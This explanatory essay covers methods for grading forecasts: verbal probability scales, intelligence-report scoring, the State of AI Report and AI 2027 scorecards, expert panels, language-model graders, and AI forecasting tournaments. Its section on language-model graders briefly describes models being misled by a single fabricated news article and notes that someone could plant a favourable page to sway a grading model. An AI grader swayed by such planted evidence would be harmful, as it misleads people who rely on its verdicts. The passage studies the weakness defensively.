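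Lehner and colleagues tried this on 14 documents about terrorism and politics in the Middle East and Africa. Two were declassified National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint judgements by the American intelligence agencies, and the rest came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's. One estimate from 2007 said that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers took this to mean a 90%, 95% and 70% chance that Syria would keep doing so, an average of 85%, and both researchers found that it did. The readers put the chance that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the researchers disagreed about what had happened, so the method gave no score.

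The documents contained 237 forecasts, and 187 received a verdict. When two researchers both gave a verdict on the same forecast, they agreed 79% of the time. The readers' numbers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, although one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%.

The inferred probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 happened, as did 17 of the 29 they put at about 70%. The published counts give a Brier score of about 0.20. Assigning every event a probability of 61%, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.24. The documents therefore contained some information, but not much. Lehner and colleagues think calibration is the fairer measure, because short reports leave out easy forecasts and mainly cover events their writers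 expect to happen. Most of the probabilities fell between 70% and 90%, so they could do little to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Readers who infer the probabilities years later risk hindsight bias. For three of the documents, readers inferred them before the events. Those forecasts were about as well calibrated as older ones from the same publisher, and they separated events from non-events better. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the two groups covered different years and one of the three documents contained 14 unlikely events that didn't happen, which made separation easier.

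A more serious criticism came after *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used the method to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* replied that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports correlated strongly with their personal forecasts. The reports may have persuaded the readers, or the readers may have read their own views into the reports, in which case the score would partly measure the readers' skill. The correlation alone can't show which happened.

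For reports on AI, the best protection is to ask readers at publication for their own forecasts before they read the text, and then for the probabilities they infer from it. Lehner and colleagues also suggest including some readers who know little about the subject. With these precautions, the method can be used alongside an author's scale. If the scale defines a term as above 66% but readers consistently infer 55%, the author may have made a good forecast but communicated it poorly.

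### When analysts record a number behind each word

A Canadian government intelligence unit avoided much of this guesswork. Its analysts on the Middle East and Africa described likelihood in words for their readers but added numbers in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast called it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and the internal number was 1 out of 10.

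Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used these numbers to score reports from March 2005 to December 2011. They started with 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two outside experts each judged the outcomes of a separate set of forecasts, plus a shared 50 as a check, and agreed on 90% of the shared ones. Mandel and Barnes then set aside unclear outcomes and a few other cases, which left 1,514 forecasts to score.

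The forecasts scored very well. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always stating the overall frequency, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their stated probabilities were typically 12.7 percentage points away from the actual frequencies. Making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, would have cut the gap to 4.6 points. However, this correction was fitted to the same forecasts it improved, and under the log score a single miss at 100% would bring an infinite penalty.

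The missing forecasts have a limited effect on the Brier score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, often because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. When Mandel and Barnes gave these outcomes partial values, the score rose to only 0.090. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Treating each of these as a 50% forecast gave a score of 0.097.

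The Canadian score of 0.074 still can't be compared directly with the 0.20 from Lehner's documents, because the questions were different. The analysts chose what to forecast, and some forecasts predicted that something would not happen. Always predicting "no change" might have done well on many of them, and comparing the analysts with that baseline would give a better idea of their skill.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes later translated verbal probabilities into numbers for a larger set of forecasts. They again found very good calibration and some underconfidence, but could code only 2,013 of the 3,622.

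### Why "could" and "plausible" resist scoring

The claim "AI could design a dangerous new virus by 2030" is consistent with any outcome. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" and its synonyms for events that were important enough to mention but too uncertain to give odds for. Analysts who use the word this way are warning readers to prepare, without making a forecast. He therefore objected to phrases such as "serious possibility", which imply odds without stating them.

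Scoring "could" as 50%, the most common answer in Wark's survey, is unfair to people who warn about rare disasters. Someone who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance would expect a Brier score of about 0.01 for stating that number, but would get 0.25 for writing that it "could" happen. A panel of readers may find clues to a probability elsewhere in the text, but otherwise they can only guess.

"Could" can also describe a capability, which is easier to check. Kent notes that "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar may simply mean that they have the capability. "AI could help a novice make a weapon" may likewise describe what current systems can do, which researchers can test, or what might happen one day. A grader should choose between these readings before looking at the evidence. The first contains no probability, so it needs a different kind of grading.

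### Do numbers give a false impression of precision?

Many analysts prefer words because they think numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the US National Intelligence Council's explanation that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". It also quotes a textbook passage questioning how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

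Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra detail contains any information. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the probabilities into a few categories, replaced each probability with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. If the detail contained no information, removing it would not worsen the scores. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

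| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence defines its terms | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three, like low, medium and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two, like "we judge" that something will or won't happen | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The detail did contain information, especially in the best forecasters' estimates. Their losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. With two categories, the 2% becomes 25% and the score rises to 0.0625.

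Using words instead of numbers worsens scores less than critics sometimes suggest. With seven well-chosen terms, most forecasters' scores worsen by less than 1%. Superforecasters' scores also worsen much less with the official American terms than with seven equal categories, probably because the official terms include narrow categories for very low and very high probabilities. However, the calculation assumes that readers know exactly what each term means, and the experiment by Budescu and colleagues suggests that few do, so the real loss from using words is probably larger.

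The worry about false precision is partly justified. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts, the median score for the whole group improved slightly. The forecasts were made an average of only 76 days before the question closed, so the experiment can't show whether the difference between 60% and 70% means anything for a claim about AI in 2040. It also can't show whether readers trust a number too much.

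Vague words can mislead readers too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

An author can avoid most of this confusion by printing a number or range beside the word every time, as Budescu and colleagues recommend. The number can be round. About three quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. A grader can score "likely (about 70%)" without interpreting the word.

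## How are claims without any probability graded?

Many predictions about AI state that something will happen without giving a numerical probability or using a word such as "likely". A grader therefore can't calculate a Brier score and has to judge how closely events matched the claim. Graders have tried verdicts with partial credit, comparisons with a scenario's timetable, panels of outside judges and, most recently, language models.

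### Verdicts with partial credit

The writers of the State of AI Report grade each of their forecasts as a hit, a partial or a miss and add a one-line reason. A partial means that the forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event was smaller than predicted, or a different company brought it about. The 69 forecasts they made from 2018 to 2025 earned 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. How accurate that is depends on how much a partial is worth:

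Accuracy = (hits + w × partials) ÷ forecasts graded

Here w is the credit for a partial, from 0 to 1.

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | No credit (w = 0) | Half credit (w = 0.5) | Full credit (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
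| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 forecasts were by far the worst if partial grades get no credit, but as good as those of 2023 and 2024 if partial grades get full credit. A reader who sees only one percentage can't tell which description is fair.

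The percentages also don't show how hard the forecasts were. When the 2025 forecasts came out, the blog post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) reported that the language model GPT-5-Pro predicted about 3.1 of the ten would come true. That falls between the strict count of 2 and the half-credit count of 4.5. The strict count is the fairer comparison if the model was estimating the chance that each forecast would come true in full. A shortfall of about one forecast could easily be bad luck.

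The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for its record, because most of its forecasts concern unusual events. However, several of the forecasts it scored as correct predicted that little would change. They include forecasts that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to dent its market position, that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments.

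Several of the 2025 partial grades went to forecasts that joined two claims. One predicted that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but the writers published their grades in October, before the November elections, so "too early to grade" would have been more accurate than "partial". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, does have a "too early" category. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

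Joint claims make half credit easy to exploit. A forecaster who always pairs a bold claim with a near-certain one will score about 50% even if every bold claim fails. Splitting such forecasts at publication and grading each part separately is safer. A forecaster can also later present a partly correct forecast as a success. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes the data centre forecast, which was graded partial, although the page discloses that grade.

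#### Were the writers fair to themselves?

Some of the hits look generous. In 2021 the writers predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (adjustable numbers). The model they cited as proof scored 89.53%, against 90.88% for the leader, and had about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both conditions, but the published reason for counting the prediction as a hit is that the model "almost matched" the leader. By the writers' own definition, the prediction was at best a partial.

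Three other hits have similar problems:

- A forecast about AI agents surpassing human performance in rich game environments counted as a hit because two systems made "progress in this direction".
- A forecast that an AI-generated song would enter one of two major charts counted because an earlier song had "already" done so and another reached number 27 in Germany.
- A forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip company counted after the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". This conflicts with the writers' rule that they never edit the original wording.

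Regrading these four hits as partials would lower the strict rate from 48% to 42% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 54%, so the overall record doesn't depend much on generous grading.

The writers have graded harshly in other cases. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called their 5 out of 10 for the 2024 forecasts "tough but fair" and quoted a reader who thought they could have claimed 7 or 8. The same post lists two of those forecasts as failures, while the scorecard now calls them partials. The blogger may have rounded partials down. An archived copy of each year's verdicts would settle this.

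Grading has also been inconsistent. A forecast that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 American election was graded as partial, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time". Other forecasts with the reason "not yet" were graded as misses.

This method takes little work, since each forecast needs only some searching and a sentence of explanation. The explanation also lets outsiders find errors like these.

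#### Could anyone grade "AGI 2027"?

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), sorted the writers' nine open forecasts for 2027 by how easily public evidence could settle them. He rated four as easy, two as medium, two as hard and one, the undefined "AGI 2027", as impossible.

A partial grade would be meaningless because the forecast contains no specific condition that could fail, and almost any progress short of AGI would count as the right direction. The writers could reasonably declare the forecast void. If they want to grade it, they should choose several definitions of AGI now and publish a verdict under each. Lee describes the Forecasting Research Institute's definition as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. The AI 2027 forecasters define it as AI at least as good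 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If AI meets every chosen definition by the end of 2027, the forecast is a hit, and if it meets none, it is a miss. If it meets only some, the grader should report the disagreement and not average the verdicts.

Lee also gives a reason for leaving AGI undefined, which is that the choice of definition largely decides the answer. He suggests that the forecast may be more a tenth-anniversary declaration than a measurement. That would be a good reason to leave the forecast out of the accuracy figures.

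### Measuring pace against a scenario

A hit-or-miss verdict is a poor fit for a long scenario, because events can follow the predicted path but arrive late. In February 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters at the AI Futures Project therefore graded their story by speed. They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that progress is on schedule, 0.5 means half as fast and 2 means twice as fast. A simple way to calculate such a multiplier is:

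Pace = time the scenario takes to reach today's level ÷ time it really took

If a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will double in eight months and it takes ten, progress is at 0.8 times the predicted pace. When the predicted progress is steady, dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain over the same period gives the same ratio. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted gain.

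Across all the measurable predictions, the forecasters estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they used this figure to adjust their dates. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and depicts AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32, which moves that milestone to the end of 2027. The forecasters also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for this moves the milestone to mid-2028.

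#### How averaging changes the answer

The 65% comes from averaging within categories and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Suppose seven predictions about computing power each have a pace of 0.95, and eight others, spread evenly over four other categories, each have a pace of 0.5. The average over all the predictions is 0.71, but the average of the five category averages is 0.59.

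The forecasters prefer categories because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't justify giving every category equal weight. The choice also changes the date of the coding milestone, which by the same arithmetic as before falls in April 2028 at a pace of 58% and in May 2027 at 84%. If forecasters fix the weights when they publish the scenario, they can avoid the suspicion that they picked a convenient average.

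#### What if the published forecast contains an error?

The forecasters had published a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow, but it showed the wrong curve. Real progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 of the pace predicted by a central path from the model they had meant to show. The same evidence therefore supports a grade of either about a third too slow or slightly ahead, depending on which prediction is used.

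The 0.66 measures how accurate the published forecast was, and the 1.04 helps test whether the model behind it was sound. A grader who wants to hold authors to what they wrote should use the published curve and report the other figure beside it, as the forecasters did. Otherwise any author could improve the grade of a failed forecast by correcting the graph afterwards.

A revised starting point can cause similar confusion. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out the low grade of 17% for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters replied that they had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, so much of that year's progress only brought it up to the scenario's starting level. For example, if uplift rises from 1.3 to 1.6 in the scenario and from 1.05 to 1.35 in reality, both gains are 0.3. But only 0.05 of the real gain is above the scenario's starting point, so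 the pace is graded as 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or 17%.

The forecasters said in a comment on their AI Futures Project post that this grade was arguably unfair to them. It correctly shows that AI was less useful than they had thought, but is a bad guide to how fast AI was improving. Averages can also hide large differences. For example, the 80% grade for company finances combined valuation, which had a pace of only 44%, with revenue, which was ahead of schedule.

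#### Later updates and the unmeasured parts

In July 2026 the forecasters added a note to the AI Futures Project post, raising the estimate to about 75% based on a preliminary analysis of new data. The project's August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method used. By then the forecasters had removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing power and split uplift into two measures. The increase from 65% therefore reflects both faster progress and a different list of predictions. Grading the original list again with the new data would separate the two effects.

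Their largest error in August was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey question to measure it. They may be right, but people look for a better measure mainly after a miss, so replacing measures this way would gradually improve anyone's record.

The forecasters graded passages without numbers by quoting them and adding comments such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate". They judged one passage about coding agents right in spirit, although few people seemed to use these agents through workplace chat programs as the scenario described. They acknowledged that another passage described something already true at publication. They also admitted clear errors. The scenario put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, while they estimated the real lead at 0 to 2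 months. In August, they called a passage about China centralising its AI projects "more of a miss".

These comments are candid but hard to check. One reader noted that a sentence about companies updating their models "frequently" did not specify how often. The reader had expected daily or weekly updates and would have graded the claim a B or B minus, while the forecasters treated it as confirmed.

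A pace multiplier is also weak evidence about parts of the story that haven't begun. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 describes ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge leap, so being on track for the ordinary part doesn't show that the leap will come. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects plenty of evidence about the leap before AI reaches that level, although he agrees that it may not be obvious. Until then, "65% of the predicted pace" measures only the early part of the scenario, and applying it to the rest is extrapolation.

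### Outside panels

Asking outsiders to grade the claims prevents the author's interest in a good grade from affecting the result. But it costs much more, and the outsiders have to work out what the author meant.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded 81 predictions for 2020, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". The predictions came from five publications of the 1990s and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army each graded the statements in their own fields. Each statement received between 4 and 10 grades, for a total of 637.

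Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if the technology existed, meaning that someone, anywhere in the world, had proved a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They didn't require widespread use, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment. Graders could score each prediction 0, about 0.25, 0.5, about 0.75 or 1.

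Partial credit helps when a technology develops in an unexpected direction. Kott and Perconti imagine a forecast that a technology will perform two functions. The technology arrives and performs one of them, but by then nobody wants the other. They think such a forecast deserves a grade between a hit and a miss.

Kott and Perconti found that overall accuracy was "quite high" by several measures, but they graded only specific predictions and excluded vague statements and publications. They also removed hedges, so a sentence saying that a technology might be possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist by 2020. This makes grading easier but tests a bolder claim than the original. Because they published in 2018, a prediction with a low grade could still have earned a high one before the deadline.

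The definition of success has a large effect on such results. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. In that study, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so an event predicted for twenty years ahead could come up to six years early or late. Kott and Perconti accepted any event that happened by the deadline, so the two results don't show that military forecasters are better.

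The ten experts often agreed completely, but on whether a tank or gun would operate without a crew, six graders gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. Kott and Perconti didn't average such grades. They chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable experts and to clear published evidence. This protects the result from a poorly informed grader, but it also gives the organisers influence over the final grade, so they should publish the original grades as well.

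#### Ray Kurzweil's grades and those of his graders

Outside grades can be very different from an author's own. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published many predictions about 2009 and 2019. He later reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu traces the often repeated claim of 86% accuracy to this count in *Futurist predictions*. In an earlier count, examined in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil called 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct". *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the results of two volunteer panels for 2009, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives those of a later panel.

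| Who graded | Predictions for | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 2009 | 94% | 6% or less |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 2009 | 86% | 14% or less |
| One volunteer panel | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Another volunteer panel | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good but that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Both can be true, since being right about even a third of specific technological claims ten years ahead may be impressive.

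Some of the gap may come from causes other than self-interest. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that Kurzweil and the outside graders divided the text into predictions differently. If a passage makes four claims and three come true, a grader who scores each claim separately records 75%, while one who requires the whole passage to be right records a miss. The graders may also have disagreed about grammar, since "Computers are invisible" could mean that all, most or some computers are invisible. Another commenter noted that misunderstandings would tend to lower the score, because a random statement about future technology is more likely to be false than true.

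The panel for 2019 shows how much such ambiguities matter. The 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of a statement's grades, which measures how far they spread out, averaged 0.97. It would have been 0 if everyone had agreed, 1.4 if the grades had been spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the panel had said "true" and the other half "false".

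The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of them false, including one that phone calls routinely project three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about the claim that computing is everywhere, so a student without a computer is "rarely an issue". They had little doubt about technology in 2019 but could reasonably disagree about what "everywhere" and "rarely" meant.

The grading date also mattered. A commenter observed that two predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The organiser had told the volunteers to grade predictions against the situation in 2019, so the pandemic did not improve the score.

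#### How much agreement is enough?

Raw agreement can flatter graders. If most claims in a set are false, two people who guess "false" most of the time will often agree. Grader agreement corrects for this:

Grader agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When agreement between graders is corrected for chance, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two researchers who checked forecasts in intelligence documents for Lehner and colleagues agreed 79% of the time. About 61% of the events had happened, and two people who each answered "yes" at random 61% of the time would agree 52% of the time. The corrected score is therefore (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.6.

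Low agreement among graders usually means that the claims are unclear or the instructions are poor. Adding graders makes the average grade more stable, but it can't show which meaning the author intended.

### Language models as graders

Language models could make outside grading much cheaper. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used them to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, mostly on politics, economics and law, and to resolve the questions in January 2026. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent searched the web and judged each question. If they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided.

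An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The models had given wrong verdicts on two of them and should have annulled two others because the required data had never appeared. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 2% to 10%. For comparison, someone who answered "no" to every question would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

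The table shows high grader agreement for the models. The corrected figures are estimates based on how often events happened in each full set of forecasts.

| Graders | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers (Lehner and colleagues) | 79% | about 0.6 |
| Two experts (Mandel and Barnes) | 90% | about 0.8 |
| Two Gemini agents with different instructions (Bosse and colleagues) | 93% | about 0.8 |
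| Two Gemini agents with identical instructions (Bosse and colleagues) | 95% | about 0.9 |
| The full system and a human expert (Bosse and colleagues) | 96% | about 0.9 |

The models had an easier task than the people in the table, because Bosse and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their draft questions, mainly those that other models had rated as very clear and easy to resolve. Models are unlikely to reach 95% accuracy on claims as vague as "agents begin to transform their professions".

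Agreement between copies of one model is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can share faults. The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any question. They tended to accept short search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed that source. Never annulling a question is a serious fault when grading claims about AI, because the correct verdict is often that nobody can tell.

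The time savings are large, since careful resolution by hand took 13 minutes per question even with help from AI. At that rate, a person would need about 15 hours for the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts and 325 hours for all 1,499 questions.

#### Hindsight and copied grades

Language models can also show hindsight bias when they judge what an old text implied or whether a forecast was reasonable at the time. A model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows may not be enough. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-blinding, in which a model withholds biasing information from itself, can help. For old forecasts, it is safer to use a model that has no web access and whose training data ends before the outcome.

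Models can also copy other people's judgements. Paleka and colleagues warn that comparing a model with human forecasters becomes circular if the model can look up the human forecasts. Grading has the same problem, because a model that searches the web for evidence about a State of AI Report forecast will probably find the published verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores make language-model judges less independent.

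In March 2026, a reader trying to regrade AI 2027 posted an estimate from ChatGPT that events were moving at 70% of the predicted pace. ChatGPT's answer described this as a modest upward revision of the forecasters' own 65%, so it was hardly an independent check. Questions about the State of AI forecasts on the prediction site Manifold have a similar weakness. The blogger who created them decided that the writers' own verdicts would settle them, so traders are predicting how the writers will grade themselves. A language model would decide only if the writers published no verdicts.

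False information could also mislead a model that grades claims. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested four models that forecast events using news articles. A single invented article changed the models' decisions in 52% of cases overall and 67% of cases about politics. The models couldn't check events from after their training, so they couldn't tell real news from invented news. The paper tested forecasting, not grading, but a grading model depends on recent articles in the same way. Someone who wanted a better grade could try to plant a favourable page.

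A person should check a random sample of a model's verdicts and every case where models disagree. In Bosse and colleagues' set, the models disagreed on 131 questions, which would take about 28 hours to check by hand.

### Which method suits which claim?

The table also includes the two methods for verbal probabilities: testing words against the author's own scale and asking readers what probability a text implies.

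| Method | Claims it suits | Cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with partial credit | Events and thresholds with a deadline | Low | Attach safe claims to bold ones, or be generous with partials |
| Pace against a scenario | A connected story with several measurable trends | Medium, and higher if key figures are secret | Choose the measures, weights or starting point afterwards |
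| Outside panel | Broad or technical claims that need expert judgement | High | Choose friendly graders, or reword the claims |
| Language models | Large numbers of clear claims with public evidence | Low per claim, plus human checks | Plant false evidence, or let the models see earlier grades |
| Author's own probability scale | Many statements that use defined words such as "likely" | Medium | Fill the record with safe statements |
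| Probabilities inferred by readers | Forecasts with undefined words such as "probably" | High | Choose readers who already know the outcome |

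## How accurate have surveys and tournaments been about AI capabilities?

Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of dated or numerical predictions about what AI will be able to do, and graders can now check many of them. Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics. But some forecasts were accurate, a few were too optimistic, and several well-known verdicts on their accuracy depend heavily on when someone graded them.

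### Benchmark scores one to three years ahead

One early test was a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up in 2021. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, they expected 57%, but the result was about 68%. They were nearly right about a video-recognition benchmark and too optimistic about the fourth, which measures how well image classifiers cope with deliberately distorted pictures.

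The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger test, a forecasting tournament, in June 2022, the same month as that MATH result. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran until October and had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

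| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, although the experts look clearly better here. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

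The climate questions suggest one reason the experts' advantage disappeared. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A grader who saw only the AI questions might mistake a general tendency to expect progress for insight into AI.

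Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than "no change", but it didn't beat "the trend continues". These results don't mean "no change" would have worked for AI benchmarks, where scores rose even faster than participants expected.

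### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A later group did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during the year, and 421 replied. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were not a typical group. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

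| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16 points | 16.7 points |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 points | 48.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
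| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |

The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. Respondents who knew about o3 had already seen more than half of the rise from 2% to 40.7%, so the forecast of 40% is less impressive than it would have been a month earlier.

RE-Bench scores the AI's starting code as 0 and a reference solution by human experts as 1. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* noted in May that AI had already beaten the median human expert, so the forecast looked good by then. The final figure is less certain than its two decimals suggest, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, although two other strong models were out and might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest that the tasks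 allow, presumably because they hadn't checked the limit.

The respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Few explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI thinks many didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because hacking skill would attract scrutiny. The respondents overestimated the SWE-bench score, reasoning that companies were training hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they reach 70%. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that the score had stopped near 80%.

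Even a simple benchmark comparison can change after publication. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction raised the forecasters' error from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

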